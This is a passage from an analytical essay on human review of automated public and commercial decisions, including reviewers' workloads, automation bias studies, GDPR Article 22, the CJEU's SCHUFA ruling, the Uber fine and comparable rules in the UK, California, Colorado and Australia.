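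This weakens the claim that people, unlike machines, give their real reasons. But Cox thinks the same uncertainty weakens the case for software, because its designers usually have to fix an objective in advance. A program that always applies the more likely reading would refuse the tenant. The designers could tell it to weigh the stakes too, but then they would have to decide how much a home counts against £300, and they may be as unsure as the judge.

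It makes sense to blame someone only if they could have acted otherwise. If a council officer had approved the November refusal, she could have apologised for it personally. But if she had only a minute for the file and no list of accounts, she would have been apologising for a mistake in code she had never seen. If a clerk had signed every Robodebt bill, the signatures would mostly have drawn blame away from the ministers and officials who chose to average people's incomes.

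An officer's judgment makes no difference to someone who really has £18,800, because the law leaves the officer no choice. Where the law does leave a choice, the outcome depends a lot on who decides. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that a 2025 study found a subset of judges who did better than the algorithm. A model trained with additional information predicted those judges' decisions better and the weaker judges' decisions worse. The better judges were probably using relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, but defendants can't choose to appear before them.

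The argument about understanding is that whoever judges you should be able to imagine being in your place. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that even if a jury reaches the same verdict as a judge would have, ordinary people have had to face what judging does to somebody. The argument is plausible, but it concerns what people are capable of, and the January officer presumably knew what it is to owe rent. Tasioulas replies that human judging is valuable partly because it always leaves open the possibility of a proper answer, so people can hope for one. That hope is reasonable for a claimant in front of a tribunal, but much less so if her file is one of several hundred on an officer's screen that day.

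### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq is the best-known sceptic of a right to a human decision. His paper *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers decisions by the state, such as those on bail and welfare. Because people design and train the software used for these decisions, he takes the right to mean that a person reviews the case after the software has classified someone. He finds no general justification for it. When people and software can both do a task, the software usually makes fewer mistakes. Officials give no reasons for many of their decisions, and requiring reasons for all of them would overwhelm the state. As for dignity, a claimant may find it worse to have a powerful stranger go through her failings and rank her in a few minutes than to have a machine do it.

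Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In a later Psyche essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he proposes that auditors or an ombudsman enforce this right by checking how often a system errs and whom the errors affect. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) takes up his idea and expects the public to become less attached to human decisions over time.

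His most practical argument is that appeals to human reviewers can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 refusals the Hales' council makes in a year are wrong. Ten of those 40 people appeal, and eight win. Of the 960 people the council refused correctly, 100 also appeal, and reviewers mistakenly award benefit to ten. The council now has 32 wrong refusals and ten wrong awards, so its errors have risen from 40 to 42.

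Huq gives evidence that human discretion can make decisions less consistent and less accurate. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which had worked as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made the results less accurate overall. Huq also doubts that the people who appeal are the ones who most need to. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate replaced its exams with predicted grades. If such predictions favour wealthy schools, and wealthy parents are quicker to appeal, then appeals widen the gap between rich and poor students.

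Huq counts all errors equally. In the council's case, eight households got rent money they were owed, and ten got money they weren't. Huq is right that wrong awards harm people too, since they use up money meant for those in need, and a wrong decision to grant bail can end in a violent crime. But a total of 42 doesn't measure how bad each mistake is, and most people would probably think it worse to lose a home than to overspend a budget by the same amount.

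Huq's evidence also comes mostly from overrides of predictions, where the reviewer often has only a hunch to add to the file the software used. But Margaret's appeal supplied a new fact, that two entries were the same account. Huq's answer to bad data is to improve it, which the council should do. But someone first has to find out that the data is bad, and an audit might find that 4% of the council's refusals are wrong without identifying them.

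Huq's own example of a terrible system is better evidence for human reviewers than he allows. MiDAS, the Michigan software behind the false findings of unemployment fraud, tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent by algorithm between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of those tags were wrong. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of the tags were wrong. Huq fairly says this is not much better than flipping a coin, but if staff had got the same rate on the automated claims, about 16,500 fewer people would have been falsely accused. The comparison is rough because the staff may have had easier cases.

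Huq points out that a mistake doesn't by itself wrong anybody, since criminal courts knowingly accept that they will convict some innocent people. That is true, but nobody concludes that an innocent prisoner should have no appeal, and an audit that improves next year's decisions does not help that prisoner. Huq also limits his argument more than its title suggests, because he thinks machines should not make decisions with an ethical element or predict something that nobody can measure properly. These points leave him with a strong case against assuming that a human appeal is a safeguard, and a weaker case against having appeals.

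### How well reviewers do

Most of the evidence about reviewers comes from experiments. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) complain that little is known about the real conditions in which people supervise automated decisions.

In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people made predictions online with a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate human. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and seven percentage points more often if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to step in on the worst recommendations, and the decisions became less accurate.

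In experiments in the Netherlands by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made officials more alert. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) found that officials who deal with the public trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgment.

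In the largest test with professionals, European Commission researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its advice as often as the other group followed the fair system's.

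The fair system reduced bias against women but not bias by nationality. Many of the professionals already preferred applicants from their own country, and they could act on that preference by overriding the system. However, those who followed the generic system may have been putting results before fairness, because the researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and the generic system was more accurate (about 91% against 85% on the data used to build the two systems). In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests first. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that individual oversight can't prevent discrimination on its own, and called for clear rules on when to override.

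Bias can pass from the software to the reviewer. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations. When a racially biased AI made recommendations, they picked the candidates it recommended up to 90% of the time.

Some of these results may reflect who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts on tasks like those in their own work. Design can also help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment in which explanations about fairness led people working with an AI system to decide more fairly.

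Governments have mostly written their rules on human oversight without evidence that it works. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect. He thinks the policies do harm because putting a person nominally in charge makes a flawed system look acceptable. In his view, an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

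### Three hundred cases a day

Rubber-stamping, or approving a recommendation without examining it, often results from lack of time more than laziness. An officer who must approve 300 refusals a day at 90 seconds each needs 7.5 hours, a full working day without a break. If reading a file properly takes six minutes, the same cases need 30 hours, or four officers.

The reviewer has even less time for each case when she overrides some of the refusals. Suppose 12 of the 300 are wrong, and each override takes 15 minutes because she has to write out her reasons. If she finds all 12, they take three hours, and she has 56 seconds for each of the other 288. Each override takes time she could have spent on ten approvals, so if her manager counts completed cases, she will look slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels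 suggested by AI and corrected fewer mistakes when correcting took extra effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations make sure overriding doesn't harm reviewers' careers, and that they train reviewers on cases known to be wrong.

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a Nevada plan for AI to draft rulings on unemployment appeals from the hearing transcript and the evidence, with a human referee to approve or revise them. The state expected to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A one-hour hearing produces perhaps 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read. If the five minutes include the referee's check, she can't read the full transcript of the claimant's hearing before approving the ruling.

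A referee's signature also makes a mistake harder to undo. Experts warned that a Nevada court can't replace the referee's judgment with its own, so it may defer to a finding that nobody checked as if the referee had checked it. Proving that a referee hadn't thought about a case would be difficult. The legal scholar Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits", but doubts that anyone could define rubber-stamping well enough to verify it.

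The officer would use her day better by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the Hales' council, that 6% of refusals rest on conflicting records and that these include three-quarters of the mistakes. Out of 300 refusals, that is 18 cases. She could spend 20 minutes on each, including a phone call, and catch nine of the 12 mistakes in six hours. The other 282 people would get no human review, but they were getting only 90 seconds each before, and their letters would no longer imply that they had received more.

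### Before the letter or after the complaint

The timing of the officer's call matters as much as how long she has. A call before the refusal goes out can prevent all three kinds of residual injury: the Hales keep their car, somebody has checked whether the record fits them, and Margaret has had her say before the decision is made. If the officer only reads the file, she may prevent the loss and give the case real consideration, but Margaret still gets no hearing.

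Review after a complaint can stop further losses and give the people who ask for it consideration and a hearing, though late. One advantage is that the complainant may bring evidence that no officer reading the file could have known to look for. So a council that calls people first still needs an appeal for the three of 12 mistakes that its officer missed.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that most thinking about human oversight focuses on the official using the software, when it should focus on whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. An officer can approve 300 refusals with great care and still leave all 300 people unable to do any of these things, while a machine might let them do all three.

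### A machine that listens

Suppose the council now uses a conversational AI system. On 11 November the system writes to Margaret that it has found two accounts, each holding £9,400, and is about to refuse her claim. She replies that they have only one account. The system compares the account numbers, finds that they match, tells her it had counted the account twice, and awards the benefit. The exchange takes four minutes.

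The person the decision is about has had notice, reasons and a real chance to change the outcome, and she has lost nothing. People disagree about whether anything considered her.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas quotes, would evaluate AI judges only by their results. He thinks it is enough for an AI judge's opinions to persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human opinions do, and the reasons it gives need only support the result. On this view, Margaret has received all the consideration there is. Tasioulas answers that a justification that played no part in producing the decision is a "fool's gold version" of one.

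A council can partly test which kind of system it has by rerunning the conversation with Margaret, which nobody can do with the officer from January. If she says that there really are two accounts, the system should now refuse. If she is angry or makes spelling mistakes, nothing should change. The council can also have her insist, without evidence, that the limit doesn't apply to her. A system that gives way to anyone who argues confidently isn't considering what people say either, and it would favour the same articulate claimants that Huq worries about.

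If the system passes, it has met the narrower duty of consideration and given Margaret more voice than an Australian aged care assessor can give anyone.

Pasquale thinks an AI system would offer a "mere simulation of appreciation" even if it had a long description of a claimant. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that First Nations women held sacred. The minister had read a summary of key submissions instead of the submissions themselves, and the judges held that he had to apply his own mind to them and appreciate who was making them. Pasquale accepts automation only for simple, low-stakes cases, such as a driver filmed going through a red light, and only if people can appeal to a human.

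Pasquale's argument is persuasive when it matters who is speaking. It mattered who those women were and what the land meant to them. It doesn't matter who Margaret is when the question is whether two account numbers match, even though the stakes, a year's rent, are high. The refugee who wanted somebody to believe her is closer to Pasquale's case, because an AI system could check her story and grant her protection without anybody believing it.

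Refusals are harder because the system has no good outcome to offer. Suppose a disabled woman asks for 56 hours of care a week. The system asks sensible questions, revises its assessment of two of her answers, and explains why it chose 40. Under the narrower duty, she can't complain that her case wasn't considered. Susienka would say that nobody has understood what the missing 16 hours mean for her life and taken the decision as their own. If she is right, improving the system's conversation won't help, but a nurse with the time and authority to change the figure would.

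There is little good evidence about what people want from a system that makes decisions about them. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even knowing that the human might make more mistakes. But they may have been hoping for leniency. Huq cites users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged", but Woebot wasn't deciding anything about them.

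The council can at least keep the system from telling the disabled woman that it understands how hard this must be, since nobody at the council can vouch for that. The system can tell her which of her answers changed the result and which didn't, and give her the name of a nurse who can overrule it.

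## Legal limits on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone, and other governments have since written their own rules. Under such rules, a council may have to give a claimant the name of someone who can overrule its software. The rules differ mainly in when a person gets involved. A law can require a person to take part before a refusal goes out, let the refused person ask for someone to review it afterwards, or only make the organisation disclose that it uses software.

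### What Article 22 covers

Under Article 22, people have a right "not to be subject to a decision" based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Legal effects include losing a statutory benefit or being turned back at a border. Examples of similarly significant effects in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment by software without human involvement. Most targeted advertising falls outside the article.

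Article 22 of the GDPR covers favourable decisions too, because granting citizenship has legal effects just as refusing it does. Norway, which applies the GDPR, therefore needs a legal basis for letting software approve clear-cut citizenship applications.

"Solely" is the hardest word in Article 22 to apply. In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidance under which a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. A decision reviewed this way falls outside Article 22. If an officer had spent six minutes carefully reviewing the Hales' claim and still missed the duplicated account, the couple would have lost the same money and had no rights under the article.

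Organisations may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The necessity test is strict, and a lender that could easily have staff read its fifty applications a week would struggle to meet it. Under the 2018 guidance, however, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. Consent must be freely given, so a public authority can seldom rely on it. For the same reason, the bargain Pasquale imagined, in which a person gets $20 a month for accepting a machine's verdict on a disability, would probably fail in the EU.

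An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter when the decision is based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

The Hales' council refused them in November 2025, while the UK still had its own copy of Article 22. At that time, public bodies could automate decisions that a law required or authorised, but they had to tell people in writing that software alone had made the decision. People then had a month to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision made by a person. The Hales' letter gave the reason for the refusal and the time allowed for a challenge, but did not mention software. So the council probably broke the law even if it was entitled to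 automate the refusal. Telling the Hales about the software would have helped only if the officer who looked at the case next had seen the list of accounts.

### A ban or a right to object

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 bans solely automated decisions or only lets people object to them. The wording favours the second reading, as does the article's place in the regulation's chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object to other uses of one's data. If that reading is correct, a lender may use software alone to refuse any applicant and need only involve a person for those who complain.

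If the law only gave people a right to object to solely automated decisions, the exception for explicit consent would be pointless. Suppose one lender uses software until an applicant objects, then gives her a human decision. A second lender gets her explicit consent first, but she can still demand human intervention because the safeguards apply to decisions based on consent. Both lenders have nearly the same duty, so the second gained nothing by asking. The consent exception makes sense only if solely automated decisions are otherwise prohibited.

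The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in its 2023 ruling on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can infringe even if nobody invokes it.

An invented example shows how much the choice between a ban on solely automated decisions and a right to object to them can matter. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people a year, 500 of them wrongly. Under a ban, staff read every refusal before it goes out and catch 60% of the mistakes, so 300 people never receive a wrong refusal. Under a right to object, 50 of the 500 ask for a review. Reviewers catch 80% of those mistakes, because complainants bring evidence, so 40 people have their refusals reversed. Three-quarters of the wrongly refused would have to complain for the right to object to correct as many mistakes as the ban prevents.

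Under the ban, staff need 1,000 hours to read all the refusals at six minutes a file, compared with 100 hours to read only those of the people who object. A lender in a hurry will cut the six minutes, and the experiments on human reviewers give little reason to expect that staff with 90 seconds a file would catch 60% of the errors.

A ban also doesn't give anyone a hearing. An officer who reads the Hales' file with care and refuses them without phoning has complied with Article 22, because a person made the decision. Where an exception applies, the couple may put their case, but an organisation can make them wait until after the refusal, and this is what usually happens. Other law sometimes requires an earlier hearing, particularly from public bodies, which often have a separate duty to hear people before deciding against them.

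### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The SCHUFA case began when a bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave the bank a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* describes how that court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covers scores that predict someone's ability to pay.

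The Court of Justice of the European Union held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, SCHUFA makes an automated decision by calculating the score, even though someone at the bank sends the refusal. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

Much of the Court's reasoning concerned a gap in legal protection that SCHUFA's argument would have opened. If the bank alone counted as making the decision, OQ would have had to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank didn't know. SCHUFA knew but would have owed her nothing under the rules on automated decisions.

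The ruling sets no numerical threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below its cutoff, it clearly draws strongly on the score. If it refuses only 55 because its staff also look at rent records and payslips, it probably doesn't. National courts have to decide the cases in between on evidence about each bank. A bank can't avoid the rule by feeding the score into its own program along with income and age, since that program would also be making a solely automated decision.

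For someone like Ray, whose lender looked only at his postcode, the ruling extends the ban to the company that supplied the score. That company now needs one of the exceptions to the ban. It has no contract with the people it scores, and many of them never agreed to be scored, so it depends on the exception for national law. The Court doubted that the German provision on scoring was good enough and left the Wiesbaden court to decide.

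### What an explanation has to contain

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was good. The Austrian authorities ordered the company to say more, and it refused, again citing trade secrets.

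Article 22 doesn't mention explanations. The preamble does, but it isn't binding, and scholars had argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed. In February 2025 the Court of Justice derived one from Article 15, which entitles people to a copy of their data and to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* summarises the ruling as requiring the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending a formula the person couldn't follow would not be enough, but explaining how a change in their data would have changed the result might be.

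Suppose the company's program starts everyone at 50 points, adds five for each year at the current address, and refuses anyone below 60. CK has 55. She would learn from a good explanation that the program recorded one year at her address and that two would have been enough. If she has lived there for six, she knows what to correct. If one year is right, she knows that the file was accurate and that the company refused her because she had moved recently. She can then argue that the rule doesn't fit her, perhaps because she moved for a better job, but the explanation doesn't oblige anyone to consider her argument.

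A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. An Austrian law normally let trade secrets prevail, but the Court ruled that a country can't decide the result of that weighing in advance.

The ruling also shows how long an explanation can take. The Austrian court sent its questions to the EU Court of Justice in 2022 and got the answer in 2025, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year. The ruling clarified the law for others, but CK had probably stopped waiting for the phone by then.

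The Court's next relevant ruling limits the same right. In a case Mondaq describes, a man in Austria signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data thirteen days later, but the optician refused. On 19 March 2026 the Court accepted that even a first request can be abusive if the company proves that the person made it only to create a claim for damages. The ruling should do little harm to someone who asks why a lender refused her, since she has an obvious honest reason. But companies may routinely allege bad faith and leave her to complain to an authority.

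### Uber's blocked drivers

In October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and blocked them permanently if the low ratings continued. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

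The authority found that Uber had broken the ban and had told drivers too little about the software. Uber has ended the practices and appealed, so the courts may still reduce or annul the fine.

The outcome of such an appeal can depend on what the company can prove about its employees' part in the decision, as an earlier lawsuit against Uber shows. British and Portuguese drivers sued in Amsterdam after Uber removed them from the app for alleged fraud. Uber answered that its software only flagged them and that specialists in its Kraków office then investigated and decided. The district court accepted this in 2021. In 2023 the appeal court applied the same article to the same facts and rejected Uber's defence, because Uber had not shown that its staff's part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. The drivers had never spoken with anyone who decided about them.

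The French case illustrates why a ban and a right to object lead to different injuries. The software might block a driver at six on a Friday evening because two passengers cancelled in a way that looked like fraud. If he can only object, he writes to Uber that night, someone reads the message on Monday, and he has lost the weekend's work. Uber could nearly make up for the lost money by paying him what he usually earns in a weekend, but he has still spent three days accused of fraud without anyone having looked into it.

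Waiting for a person to review suspected fraud may let a thief keep taking money all weekend, but Uber could hold back the suspicious payments and leave the driver on the road, or pay somebody to be on duty at weekends. Low ratings build up over weeks, so those cases can wait until Monday.

The authority's finding concerns how Uber made its decisions, and it doesn't depend on whether the drivers were innocent. Some of the drivers the software blocked may have cheated their passengers, but Article 22 protected them too. In this respect, it resembles the view that people are owed a proper decision whatever the outcome.

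None of the fine goes to the drivers, though it comes to about €4.8 million for each of the 171 who complained. A driver who wants his lost income has to claim damages separately under Article 82. The fine can still make the ban expensive to ignore. A right to object deters a company much less, since the company can correct only the few cases in which somebody objects.

### The reform in Brussels

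The European Commission wants to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR through its Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. The package dates from 19 November 2025 and is still a proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The article's new opening would drop the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and instead state that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations that are now exceptions.

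The new wording is arguably a clearer ban than the old one, because "may ... only where" makes clear that an organisation without an exception is acting unlawfully even if nobody objects. But a conditional permission invites companies to start by assuming that these decisions are allowed, and people would lose a right they can cite in a letter.

The bigger change is in the contract exception. The Commission would let software decide when the decision is necessary for a contract, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". Today, a lender with fifty applications a week has trouble claiming necessity because its staff could read them. Under the proposal, it could probably automate every refusal, as long as it needed to make a credit decision before signing a contract. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention but would have to ask for it. For credit, the ban would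 in effect become a right to object, an interpretation the Court had rejected.

National governments, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to remove the change to the article's structure. The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restored the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, moved the exceptions into the same paragraph, and kept the safeguards of human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest the decision.

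On 7 October, ambassadors failed to agree on the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus. They adopted it on 21 October. The text runs to 179 pages, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Most of the argument was about trade secrets and cookies. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, Tomas Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Lexie White's summary for a privacy professionals' association, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes changes on sensitive data and AI training but none on automated decisions. The Council therefore probably kept the approach of its June draft, though a summary of so long a text is weak evidence about one paragraph.

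Parliament hasn't voted. Its members tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects a position in February 2027. A joint draft report by two of its committees, published in June, largely preserves the current safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). If both institutions keep to this position, the Commission's version is unlikely to survive negotiations. Because the phrase about whether a decision "could be taken otherwise" is short, negotiators could restore it in a late compromise, and it would matter more to applicants than the opening sentence.

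### The same applicant under other laws

The other laws are easier to compare by applying each one to the same person, the woman whose job application nobody opened because software ranked it too low. She then got a letter thanking her for her application and mentioning "careful consideration".

| Law | Applies from | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | May 2018 | Before the decision, but usually after it where an exception applies |
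| EU, AI Act Article 14 | December 2027 | Before, through the design of the system |
| EU, AI Act Article 86 | In practice, probably December 2027 | After, through an explanation |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | After, with a ban beforehand only for sensitive data |
| California, privacy agency's rules | 1 January 2027 | Notice before, then an opt-out before or an appeal after |
| Colorado, 2026 act | 1 January 2027 | Notice before, then explanation and review after |
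| Australia, Privacy Act amendment | 10 December 2026 | Disclosure only |

Under the GDPR, her employer would have needed an exception to the general ban on making significant decisions about people solely by software. With 50 applicants, it could hardly have claimed that deciding by software alone was necessary, so it would have acted unlawfully before she got the letter. With 20,000 applicants, it might have qualified, and she could then have asked for a person to look at her application. The employer should also have told her about the software when it collected her data.

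#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to build these systems so that people can oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop the system.

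Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs how a system is designed and doesn't require anyone to read each application. An employer could comply by having a trained employee with a working override button watch the software reject 20,000 people in an afternoon. Article 14 makes meaningful review possible, and Article 22 of the GDPR sometimes requires it. Both are needed to come close to ensuring that a person with the right tools looks at a case in time.

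Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers decisions that a person made based on the system's output. If a recruiter had rejected the woman after skimming the ranking, Article 22 might not have applied, but Article 86 would still have entitled her to an explanation, though not to a new decision.

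Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the duties for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The Council adopted that law on 29 June and it took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The postponement covers the parts of the act that define and regulate high-risk systems. Article 86 is in another part, so on paper it may already apply, but the definition of the high-risk systems it refers to isn't yet in force. An applicant who tried to use it now would probably face a dispute over whether it applies instead of receiving an explanation.

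The AI Act also doesn't cover many of the harms described so far, because it doesn't treat software that only carries out rules people wrote as AI. That would exclude both the program that counted the Hales' savings twice and the Australian program that divided incomes by 26. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply however simple the software is.

#### The United Kingdom

Britain replaced its copy of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now let software make significant decisions alone on almost any legal ground for using personal data, provided it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old ban still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, unless the person gives explicit consent, or the decision has a basis in law or a contract and there is also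 a substantial public interest. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The employer can therefore lawfully reject the woman by software, whether it has 50 applicants or 20,000. She is better off than before in one respect, because the employer must now tell her about the decision without waiting for her to ask. The letter about "careful consideration" wouldn't meet this requirement, but if employers comply, applicants will at least know that there is something to challenge.

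The change is defensible, because the old ban was hard to apply and organisations could avoid it by adding a member of staff who approved everything. An openly automated refusal with a quick appeal to a person may serve applicants better than one that a person only pretends to have decided. But the British rule works only if people appeal, and appeals seem to be rare wherever they have been counted. The change does less damage to people refused a loan, which the bank can still grant next week, than to people refused a job, which may have been filled by then.

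The remaining ban covers some of the worst cases. Software that sets hours of home care uses health data, so a council would need a clear basis in law and a substantial public interest to let it decide alone. But the Hales' claim contained figures about savings, income and rent, so under today's rules the council could refuse them again in the same way, as long as it told them that software had made the decision and gave them a person to talk to.

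#### California

California's privacy agency has adopted rules for businesses that use software to make significant decisions about loans, housing, education, work or health care without real human involvement. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules' definition of human involvement is stricter than most. The person involved must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

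California requires a business to tell people beforehand that it uses such software and to explain on request how it reached a decision about them. The business must also let them opt out, which would involve a person before the decision, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. The business can thus choose between prevention and correction. Most will probably choose the appeal, because only some of the people they refuse will use it, whereas anybody can opt out before knowing the result.

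Under a separate exception for hiring, an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The woman would have seen a notice before she applied and could have asked afterwards how the software had ranked her, but she couldn't have insisted at either point that a person read her application.

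The rules also cover less lending than they seem to, because California's privacy act exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers. They apply only to businesses, so a Californian who loses benefits because of a state agency's software has to rely on other laws.

#### Colorado

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI decisions. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by high-risk systems, assess the systems' effects, explain adverse decisions and, where technically feasible, offer an appeal with human review. Businesses objected to the cost. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced the act with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

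The new act drops the old law's duty of care and assessments, the parts that applied before anybody was refused. A company must still tell people that it uses software in important decisions. After an adverse decision, it must explain the software's role, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The woman could find out that software had ranked her and ask for somebody to read her application, but the employer could answer that reviewing thousands of rejections wasn't commercially reasonable. Unlike Article 22, the act isn't limited to decisions that software makes alone, so she would keep these rights even if a recruiter signed the rejection.

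Colorado's retreat is a warning about preventive rules in general. These rules add costs to every decision, including the correct ones, and companies can calculate those costs in advance, but the people the rules protect don't know that they would otherwise be harmed.

#### Australia

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. The policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they only contribute to.

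This is broader than Article 22, because it includes software that advises officials, and it covers government agencies as well as larger companies. But it doesn't give people someone to talk to, an explanation of their own case or a way to contest the decision. The rejected applicant could learn from the employer's policy that it uses software to select candidates, but not whether the software had rejected her.

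A public list can help journalists, unions and regulators find systems that individual applicants can't see, and it would make a lawsuit like Derek Mobley's easier to start. It would have helped much less with Robodebt. If the duty had existed in 2016, the agency would have told Dan in its policy that a program used his income records to calculate debts, but it would not have had to tell him that the program divided his annual income by 26.

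## What courts award after a decision has been corrected

The council paid the Hales their £6,240, and rules about who may decide can do nothing more for them. To compensate them for the remaining harm, a court would first have to accept that they still had an injury after the council paid, and then decide how much to award. American, European and human rights courts all accept in some cases that an injury can remain after a decision is corrected, but they disagree about what the person must prove. Awards range from one dollar to €50,000.

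### One dollar

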